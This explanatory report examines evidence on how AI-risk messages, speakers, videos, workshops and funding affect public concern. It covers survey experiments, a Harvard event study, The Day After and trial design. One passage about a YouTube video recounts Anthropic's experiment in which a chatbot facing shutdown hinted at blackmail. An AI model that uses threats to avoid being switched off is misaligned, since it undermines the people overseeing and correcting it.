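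Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy, and they didn't want AI as a tutor for children. The firm appears to have written both scripts, so the optimistic one may not have made the strongest case. A company that described a documented medical success might do much better than one that made promises, for the same reason that a documented failure helped the other side.

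Most coalition members will hear these messages second-hand, from whoever went to the session. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested*, a page from a service that tests messages on simulated audiences, gives an example of how a message might change along the way. After three retellings, a claim that AI companies had spent $175 million on elections became a remark that some people want to stop technology firms from donating to campaigns. The retellers were simulated too, so this is only a guess about how people talk. A union could easily check it by asking members, a week after a steward's talk, what the steward had said.

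### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the direct message fear it works so well that people thinking about extinction will stop caring about biased hiring software. The signatories of the Bletchley letter had a similar worry about the government.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about each kind of risk.

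The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they had read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Fabrizio Gilardi saying the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Speakers who mention extinction need not worry that the audience will forget about job losses. Present harms worried people more than extinction did, even after they had read about extinction, so speakers who start with those harms are starting with what already concerns most of their audience.

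The experiments also cast doubt on the argument from terror management theory. If people reliably shut out messages about mass death, headlines about the end of humanity shouldn't have raised their concern. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took the theory from other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI. However, a headline is a brief, mild exposure, and an hour on the same subject might produce more resistance and might also wear people out.

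Hoes and Gilardi measured concern shortly after people had read headlines. Years of coverage could have a different effect, and so could a speaker who tells an audience that present harms are trivial by comparison. Organisers can at least avoid such statements.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

These coalitions assume that people will accept messages from a union steward or a pastor that they wouldn't accept from a stranger. Surveys of trust seem to support this. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. Among those who trusted someone, university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists ranked well. The institute is itself one of those non-profits, so it had an interest in this result.

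University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that American adults weren't polarised over AI, but that Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. A congregation with members of both parties might therefore be more receptive to the topic of AI than to a scientist speaking about it.

However, experiments that vary the speaker have found little effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI's effect on the environment or no text. The text was either positive or negative, and its source was either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The table gives the difference in ratings compared with people who read nothing.

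| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a text made a large difference and the speaker made almost none. The speaker clearly affected only one of the outcomes they measured, people's interest in an AI-equipped fridge. They cite an earlier study of home heating in which the choice among four kinds of messenger also made no difference.

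Two of their other results matter to anyone who teaches through local grievances. People who read the negative text became about ten points gloomier about AI's effect on humanity in general, although the text was only about energy. A dispute over a data centre might affect people's wider view of AI in the same way, though becoming gloomier isn't the same as learning more. Every version of the text also made people feel less well informed, by four or five points out of 100. That may be a good sign, since people often discover how little they know when they start to learn about a subject, but it would look like failure on a feedback form.

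*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. A policy message was just as persuasive when its label named an AI as the author as when it named a human expert. In Zhang's (2026) data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 635 Chinese adults saw a social media post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, the government and AI companies. The published data file does not include an analysis of which source people believed.

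These experiments don't refute the case for trusted speakers, because they leave out most of what a trusted speaker does. The participants had agreed to take a survey and had a text in front of them, and in Zhang's experiment they couldn't leave the page for 40 seconds. A steward may help most before the talk begins, by getting people to attend when they would otherwise ignore it. The scientists and journalists in these studies were also strangers whom participants encountered only on a screen.

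No published experiment seems to have compared a union leader or a pastor with an outside expert on AI risk. The closest evidence that the speaker matters comes from the dial tests, in which conservatives discounted what the heads of AI companies said. But the August script changed both the evidence and the speakers, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives.

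A speaker who relies on experts also has to describe their views accurately. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports researchers' answers to an open question about what worries them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, a larger group named the control of future advanced AI, and many more worried about how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. A speaker can truthfully say that hundreds of experts have warned about extinction, but not that extinction is what experts worry about most. A pastor who makes the second claim will lose some of the trust that made him a good choice of speaker.

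That is an argument for training trusted speakers properly. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist with a background in climate campaigns reports finding nobody who trains doctors, clergy and other trusted non-experts to talk about AI to sceptical adults. But some librarians and union leaders have had such training, although most of them teach people who chose to come. The writer's model is Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies what different groups value and whom they trust, shares the results for free and trains people to use them. It stays neutral between political parties, and its work has been used by local councils that wouldn't take advice from a campaign group.

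A union federation could test whether its members respond better to a steward or to a visiting academic. It could give the same half-hour talk to forty locals, with a steward speaking at half of them and an academic at the other half, assigned at random. Attendance would show whether the steward draws a bigger audience. A few questions at the end would show whether members believed the steward more or only enjoyed the event more.

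## Measuring how many people are reached and what changes

Organisers usually judge a talk by how many people came, because attendance is easy to count. A slightly better measure is contact hours, the number of people multiplied by the time each person spent. A 90-minute library workshop for 20 visitors, about the average for the AI Safety Awareness Project, comes to 30 contact hours. If 120 people log in to a one-hour union webinar and half of them leave after 20 minutes, the union will probably report 120 attendees, but the webinar comes to 80 contact hours.

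Neither figure shows whether anybody learned anything. They do show scale, though, and on scale a workshop can't compete with online video.

### Workshops and paid video creators

ControlAI, the campaign group that won over many British parliamentarians, has made its own videos and paid established creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had together drawn just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode that ControlAI sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's YouTube science series, drew 1.8 million.

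Like a library branch or a union local, a creator with a large following supplies an audience that already trusts him, but he also has his own opinions. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This probably gives his viewers a fairer picture, though a sponsor might have hoped he would stick to one message.

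Other groups train creators. The Frame Fellowship took on about a dozen for eight weeks and required them to devote 60% of their output in that time to AI's effects on society. Some had been making videos about romance novels or climate change. One of the fellows, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London. She covers AI mostly through work and jobs. About 70% of her TikTok audience are women, and her viewers include people in East Africa and the African diaspora whom the workshops in American libraries don't reach.

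View counts can mislead, because a view can last a few seconds and one person can account for several. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot that was due to be switched off hinted at blackmail. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, and it reached 10 million views. The new title didn't improve the lesson, so the view count is mostly evidence of the title's appeal.

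Even so, if each view of the SciShow episode lasted five minutes, viewers spent 150,000 hours watching it, as much time as 5,000 library workshops would provide.

### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

Funders want to know what those hours cost and whether some are worth more than others. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a unit for comparing AI safety videos. The title refers to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that donors can change the assumptions. Their formula is:

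Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where creators didn't supply their own data, the estimate assumed that an average viewer watched 33% of a video. The last three terms are judgements:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and normally falls between 0.1 and 100. It rises with a viewer's influence, resources or intelligence, and could reach a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president.
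- **Fidelity** compares how well a video conveys an important message with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. If someone would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.5.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the video carries the message the evaluator most wants people to hear, and −1 if it carries the opposite message.

Suppose a ten-minute video cost $3,300 and got 100,000 views. If viewers watched a third of it on average, they spent about 330,000 minutes, or 100 minutes per dollar. An evaluator who sets audience at 4, fidelity at 0.5 and alignment at 0.75 multiplies this by 1.5 and gets 150 adjusted minutes per dollar. A colleague who sets them at 2, 0.25 and 0.5 multiplies it by 0.25 and gets 25. The first rating is six times the second, even though the two evaluators agree on every fact about the video.

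Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar and compared this with other ways of buying attention. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship*, a proposal to pay twenty creators for three months, uses a lower figure and calls the opportunity "attention arbitrage".

| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | About 8 |
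| A Super Bowl advertisement | About 8, or 24 after weighting for its mostly American audience |
| Paying people the world's average income to watch | 10 |
| AI safety videos, according to Mox | About 120 |
| Good AI safety channels, according to Abramovitch and Chen | 150 to 300, after weighting |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because its figure has already been multiplied by the weights. The advertising figures also exclude the cost of producing the content shown. Still, Mox's figure is at least twelve times the figure for paying people to watch, so only a large error would eliminate that advantage.

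Large errors happen. In the comments on the estimate, the maker of a TikTok channel recalculated his score as 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with the published 18. He argued that the estimate of his viewing time was too low by a factor of about ten, and that his work had cost $8,000 rather than $24,000. Marcus Abramovitch was open to correcting the viewing data but stood by the cost. He had counted 13 weeks of the creator's time, most of it unpaid, at $2,000 a week, the rate the creator was requesting in a grant application. That seems right, since a project that relies on unpaid work will look more expensive once people are paid. But disagreements about viewing time and cost can change a score twentyfold, even without any dispute about the weights, and the creator also thought his weight should be ten times higher.

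The weights raise a bigger problem for public education. Viewers count for more if they are influential or at a turning point in their careers, and Miles's audience scored highly partly because three people told Abramovitch that Miles's videos led them to work in AI safety. This suits a funder who wants to recruit researchers, but a coalition of unions and libraries wants to reach people whom nobody else is trying to recruit, and it would score lower for reaching them. The alignment term also rewards persuasion, so a video that gave the best arguments for and against a pause in AI development would score lower than one that gave only the side the evaluator prefers.

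The unweighted cost per hour is still useful. Mox's figure works out at 50 cents per hour of viewing. If a library workshop costs $300 in staff time, travel and preparation, its 30 contact hours cost $10 each, so an hour in the library has to do 20 times as much good as an hour of video to be equally cost-effective. It might, because visitors can ask questions and a trainer can see who is confused. But nobody seems to have measured how much people learn from either.

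### The Harvard event

The most detailed figures for a public talk on AI risk come from Harvard, where Nate Soares spoke about his book on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

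*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, surveys the audience at an event that about 180 people attended. On their phones, 129 people answered an anonymous survey before the event and 113 answered the same questions afterwards. The paper analyses the responses of the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched.

In the main question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median from 50% to 70%.

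Those two increases differ so much because of how people answered. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle answer, the 45th lowest of 89, so it can only jump from one midpoint to another. Suppose 44 people had answered 60% or more before the talk, and one other person then moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median would rise by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, but the average would rise by only 20/89, or about 0.2 points.

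More than one listener at Harvard changed their answer, but 54 of the 89 gave the same answer before and after. The typical listener therefore didn't change their answer, even though the median rose by 20 points.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Same answer | Moved down | Average change, in points |
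|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Nine of the 15 people with little prior exposure (60%) raised their estimate, and none of the self-described experts did. This pattern is plausible, because people hearing an argument for the first time have more to learn from it. But with so few people, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths.

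Another problem with the pattern is that the survey asked about prior exposure only after the event. People who had just learned a great deal might well decide that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while those who had heard nothing new might choose a higher category. That would produce some of the pattern even if real prior knowledge made no difference. Asking the question on arrival would have avoided this.

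The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

Those starting figures show how unusual the audience was. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a very similar question, though it didn't assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. People who attend an evening talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not representative of the public, and those in the matched results may not be representative of the audience. About half the audience is missing from those results, including 40 people who answered beforehand but not afterwards. Some of them may have left early because the talk didn't impress them. If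 none of the missing people changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about three points.

The study had no control group, so the researchers couldn't subtract the effect of answering the same question twice, or of wanting to be polite to a speaker who was still in the room. They didn't contact participants again, so the gain may have disappeared within a week. The two men on stage also wrote the study. They published their questions and discussed self-selection and social pressure, but an independent evaluator would have been better placed to choose which result to present first.

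Even a perfect study of this kind would not show whether the people who raised their estimates became better informed. They did if the true risk is 70%, but if it is 5%, they were already far too worried and their estimates became slightly less accurate. A host that wants to educate could ask people, before and after the event, to explain one argument for serious risk and one against it. The host could then tell whether they had learned something without first having to settle how dangerous AI is.

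The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to generalize from. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a larger group with a better design. He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them to read one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Most experts' views are probably too settled for a short text to change, though a small sample can easily miss a small effect.

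### What short readings do

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four explanations of catastrophic risk. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 online for $125.71. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they had become more concerned, and about as many said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

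This would be a remarkable success for three minutes' work, but Wilson didn't measure concern before the reading. He only asked people afterwards how it had affected them. Most people can guess what answer a researcher hopes for after he gives them an alarming text, and friends and relatives can guess even better. Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size as evidence that the texts shifted people's concern. But the statistic he used, Cohen's f, measures how much the effects of the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had alarmed everyone equally. Those differences were also small enough that they could be due to chance.

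Asking people the same question before and after gives a much less favorable result. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

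The first round, which was much smaller, had the opposite result. Each argument was followed by counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This suggests that an effect measured without objections will shrink or reverse when people meet the objections later, as many will. The result is stronger evidence for this than for the idea that teachers should leave out the other side, as a campaigner might.

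AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, labelled as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. People rated it the third most compelling of eleven arguments, but it did poorly at raising their estimates. This suggests that when people tell an organiser a talk was "compelling", their praise may show little more than that they were listening. People's estimates also moved more in both directions when they answered with a slider than with buttons or a text box, presumably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

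Of these tests, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) best shows what a comparison group adds, although it was designed to test whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. It found that such language makes little or no immediate difference. Of the 815 people in the analysis, 718 read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. The other 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, with extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment.

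| Average score on a five-point scale, coded 0 to 4 | Before "Doomsday" | After "Doomsday" | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm | 2.17 | 1.85 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

People who read the warnings thought worse of AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. Those who read the neutral text moved slightly the other way, leaving a gap of about half a point on both questions, or roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale. That is a substantial effect for a reading session, but the researchers didn't follow up with anyone afterward. Participants' views on whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other workers hardly changed.

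In the last row, people who had just read about AI seeking power seemed slightly less worried about losing control of it. Hou and colleagues treat that result as inconclusive. But they used different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. People first judged whether AI can influence opinions, and later whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Every group's score fell, but the "Doomsday" group's fell least, so the warnings may well have raised concern about control compared with the other readings. An organiser with a pre/post survey and no control group would have concluded that the warnings reduced concern.

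### *The Day After*: a hundred million viewers

None of these AI studies checked what people thought months later or dealt with a mass audience. Researchers had a chance to do both in 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Studies from the time give only partial support to AI campaigners who cite the film as proof that a vivid story can move the public.

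About 100 million people watched *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, tens of millions more than expected. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how groups that wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained copies in advance and built a campaign around the broadcast. They organised viewing parties and wrote a manual for members who might have to talk to reporters. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes within about two days. Another group planned a hundred community forums. In Lawrence, the Kansas town where much of the film is set, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil. Coalitions on AI risk have not yet had an opportunity on that scale.

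Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans just before and just after the film, on the evening it aired. The few hours between the two sets of interviews left little time for other news to affect the answers. They found no change in people's views on armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Support for President Reagan, whose arms policy the freeze campaigners opposed, unexpectedly rose.

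That last result is less strange given that ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, as soon as the film ended. He argued that the horror of nuclear war was why the United States needed its deterrent. Campaigners had got the country to think about nuclear war that evening, and the government used the occasion to make its own case. A coalition on AI should expect companies and politicians to do the same.

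Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked different questions and got a different result. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found large changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, how likely they thought it was, and whether they expected or wanted to survive one. People felt less able to do anything about the danger, yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against it, especially if they had seen the film. Steyaert (1985) had predicted that viewers' intentions would weaken because the film frightened people without offering a clear way to remove the threat, but the household survey did not find this drop.

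Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the weeks of controversy beforehand, which non-viewers could hardly avoid. If they are right, comparing viewers with non-viewers would badly underestimate the broadcast's effect, because the non-viewers had received part of the treatment too. It would also help explain why the telephone surveys found so little, since people would already have heard the argument before the broadcast. Alternatively, two weeks of frightening news could have changed viewers and non-viewers alike, because relations with the Soviet Union were very tense that autumn.

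Opinion on policy may also have had little room to move, since by 1982 polls had found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a nuclear freeze. AI campaigners face the same difficulty, because nine in ten voters in the Quinnipiac poll already called AI guardrails important. Support for regulation can barely rise, so a coalition measuring its success would learn more by asking what people know, or how AI ranks among the issues they care about.

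There is little evidence about the film's lasting effects. Overpeck describes high school students in New York and Chicago who discussed the film six months later. One was about to vote for the first time and thought the film had helped to make nuclear weapons a major issue for him. Another called it a "flop" that he and his friends had soon tired of discussing. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film had left him "greatly depressed", but Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Overpeck concludes that the film drew many people into an existing debate without changing its terms.

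*Impact of Films*, a more recent and smaller study, also found that most of the immediate changes did not last. It measured young people's attitudes to the elderly after they watched a film about old people. Undergraduates' negative attitudes got worse while postgraduates' assessments improved, so an average over both groups could have come out near zero and hidden both effects.

### A trial that could find a modest effect

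An organiser can avoid most of these problems by running a randomised trial, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do before booking a room. Suppose a coalition has a workshop on AI risk and a test of what people know about the subject, scored from 0 to 100. It wants to be able to detect an average gain of 5 points. The number of people needed in each arm (the group that gets the workshop and the group that doesn't) is:

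n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real effect of the chosen size. SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 25, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25, or 392 people per arm.

That sample would be enough if each person attended alone. But people in the same workshop share a trainer and a neighbourhood, and one loud sceptic can affect the whole room, so their scores tend to be similar. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-group correlation, which is 0 if people in a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. They then multiply the required sample by 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation. For groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 19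 × 0.05, or 1.95, so a workshop of 20 people supplies about as much information as ten people attending alone. The trial therefore needs about 765 people, or 39 workshops, per arm.

The size of the effect matters far more than anything else in the formula, because halving it quadruples the sample:

| Average difference to detect | People per arm, ignoring groups | People per arm, in groups of 20 | Workshops per arm |
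|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | About 190 | 10 |
| 6.4 points, the average rise at Harvard | 240 | About 470 | 24 |
| 5 points | 392 | About 765 | 39 |
| 2.5 points | 1,568 | About 3,060 | 153 |
| 1.3 points, the average rise in the AI Impacts test | About 5,800 | About 11,300 | 566 |

A coalition that runs three workshops learns almost nothing from measuring the results, whether it finds no effect or a big improvement.

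The assumed standard deviation of 25 is reasonable. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Brazilians estimated what percentage of their compatriots held certain views on climate change. The standard deviations of their estimates were 24.8 in the group that saw a message about public agreement and 28.8 in the control group. At 28.8, the trial would need 51 workshops per arm rather than 39. The correlation of 0.05 is more of a guess, and a pilot with a few groups would help to estimate it.

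The control arm can still get the workshop, but later. The coalition could recruit 78 groups that all want it, such as union locals and parish groups, and draw lots to decide which 39 get it in spring and which wait until autumn. Both arms would take the test in early summer. This design also removes much of the self-selection problem, because every group in the trial asked for the workshop. The result would apply only to groups like these, but they are the ones a coalition can teach.

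At Harvard, only about half the audience gave usable answers on the same evening, and the share would probably be lower at a follow-up six months later. If ten of every 20 people answered, the coalition would need about 57 workshops per arm. The number does not double to 78 because the answers of ten people from one room overlap less than those of 20. Testing people before the workshop as well would reduce the number again. If first and second scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the required sample roughly in half.

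Existing groups could do all of this. The library project had run more than 50 workshops by January 2026. At $300 each, 39 workshops would cost about $12,000, and the testing might cost several times that. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on people who make content about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One month of that budget would probably pay for both the workshops and the testing, and so provide the first good evidence on whether any of this teaching works.

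### Why national polls can't settle it

Even a successful campaign is usually far too small for a national poll to detect, though campaigners are often tempted to use polls as a cheaper measure and take some of the credit when worry about AI rises after a campaign. Suppose that all 10 million views of Spartz's video came from different American adults, and that each of them became 6 points more worried, as at Harvard. They would make up under 4% of the country's adults, so the national average would rise by about 0.2 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points for a typical poll of 1,000 people.

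A change big enough to show up in a poll almost certainly has causes besides the campaign. Between one poll and the next, Americans may hear about a teenager's suicide, a wave of layoffs or an AI agent that broke into another company's systems. Campaigns also tend to launch when the subject is already in the news, because that is when reporters return calls and donors give, so worry would rise after most campaigns, including useless ones. Polls could just as easily miss the effect of a successful campaign if it ran in a month with little AI news.

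Comparing places is more promising. The Future of Life Institute aimed its 2026 advertisements at five states, and people in the other 45 heard much the same national news. If worry rose by 8 points in the five states and by 6 points in similar states without the advertisements, the best estimate of their effect would be 2 points. To make this comparison, the institute would have needed to poll several thousand people in each set of states before the advertisements began, and ideally would have chosen the states at random. With only five states, one local dispute over a data centre could distort the result. A campaign in 40 media markets, with 20 chosen at random to go first, would give a much clearer answer for the same advertising budget.

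## Money, organised opposition and the step from concern to action

The workshops, and any trial of them, need funding. Most members of these coalitions can offer a room and some staff time but little cash. Government grants have sometimes filled the gap, but a change of policy can end them quickly, as unions and libraries have found. The other possible funders are AI companies and donors who worry about AI.

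### Who pays, and on what terms

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they aimed mainly at elite institutions. Paying to reach the public is newer. The Future of Life Institute's fund for creators had supported 30 projects by April 2026. The institute can afford this largely because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

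Some safety groups operate with very little money. AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* reports that nobody there draws a salary. Donations pay for advertisements, a chatbot that argues AI could kill everyone, and copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for influential people. The group pays 10 to 50 cents per click, compared with about $15 per visitor for a $300 library workshop. But someone who clicks may stay for only two seconds, and the group's evidence of persuasion comes from chatbot users who chose to rate how much the chatbot had changed their minds.

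Company-backed programmes are far larger. A former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor launched the non-profit RAISE US in June 2026 with more than $500 million, about 400 times what the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on creators in a year. According to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and the president of the AFL-CIO sits on its advisory board. It plans to help people who lose work to AI find other jobs, which is useful but won't teach them much about other risks.

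Gifts can also come with conditions. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says the company barred the group from spending this money on elections. Such a condition is weaker than it sounds, because a group that gets restricted money for its advertisements can move its other donations to election work.

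### The coalition that OpenAI paid for

In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). The two organisations then proposed rival ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint measure would require age checks, restrict simulated romance and ban advertising aimed at children.

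A campaign committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition began asking child safety groups for support. Its February emails described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the fine print of an attached flyer. By March, that fine print was gone. The San Francisco Standard uncovered these details in an investigation, which the software company Mysterium VPN summarises on its blog, and found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

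Two of the coalition's 14 listed members left when they learned who was paying. A third first heard of the connection from the Standard's reporter. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* that Josh Golin of Fairplay had declined to join once he found out.

Wilkins calls the funding secret, which isn't quite right. OpenAI had announced its support for the measure in January, and its *Statement of Members* (2026), a form for California's campaign finance regulator, gives the committee's full name, which includes "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the committee could have found this. But few small charities check official filings before answering an email about child safety, and these emails gave them no reason to.

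The omission mattered because many groups objected to what OpenAI wanted. EPIC (2026), the privacy group that belongs to the People's AI Action Plan, joined others in asking the company to withdraw the measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Common Sense Media could reply that a compromise with OpenAI had a better chance of becoming law than a measure the company would spend millions to defeat. The groups could not weigh those arguments without knowing who was paying.

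Two organisations left and were taken off the list, but the coalition had already used their names. Organisations are better protected if they ask every convener, before signing, who pays and who wrote the text.

### Company money and safety money

There is a decent case for taking company money. Companies that profit from a risky product should arguably help pay to teach people about it, and some courses, perhaps including the teachers' academy, would not exist without their money.

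The main objection to company funding is that a course may leave out material such as a lesson on refusing to use AI. A trainer who wants the grant renewed may drop the lesson without being asked. The course can also look independent when it isn't, and the organisation hosting it may lose some of its members' trust.

Safety donors usually have the advantage of having nothing to sell to the audience. But many of them already believe that AI could kill everyone, and they may judge a course by how many people leave it agreeing. Some also have financial ties to the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, invested early in Anthropic. Super PACs linked to the industry accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour that company. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises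 the company's safety practices, thinks many in the movement are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies badly.

Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist while civil rights get too little attention. Similarly, a library or congregation that takes either side's money looks partisan.

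The same rules would suit both kinds of donor. The convener should publish the agreement, give the donor no say in the syllabus and let each host add counterarguments. It should also be able to continue without any one donor. California's teachers asked their national union to publish its agreement, and few conveners seem to do so unprompted.

### The industry's campaign

Organised opposition to AI regulation grew quickly in 2025. That August, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to overtake the United States in AI (Fortune, 2025).

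The network also argues that regulation protects established companies, and that one national law should replace the states' separate ones. Both arguments have some merit, because a start-up with ten employees would find it harder than Google to comply with fifty different laws. But a national law could be strict or light, and Leading the Future wants a light one. The cost to start-ups is also a poor argument against rules that apply only to the largest AI systems.

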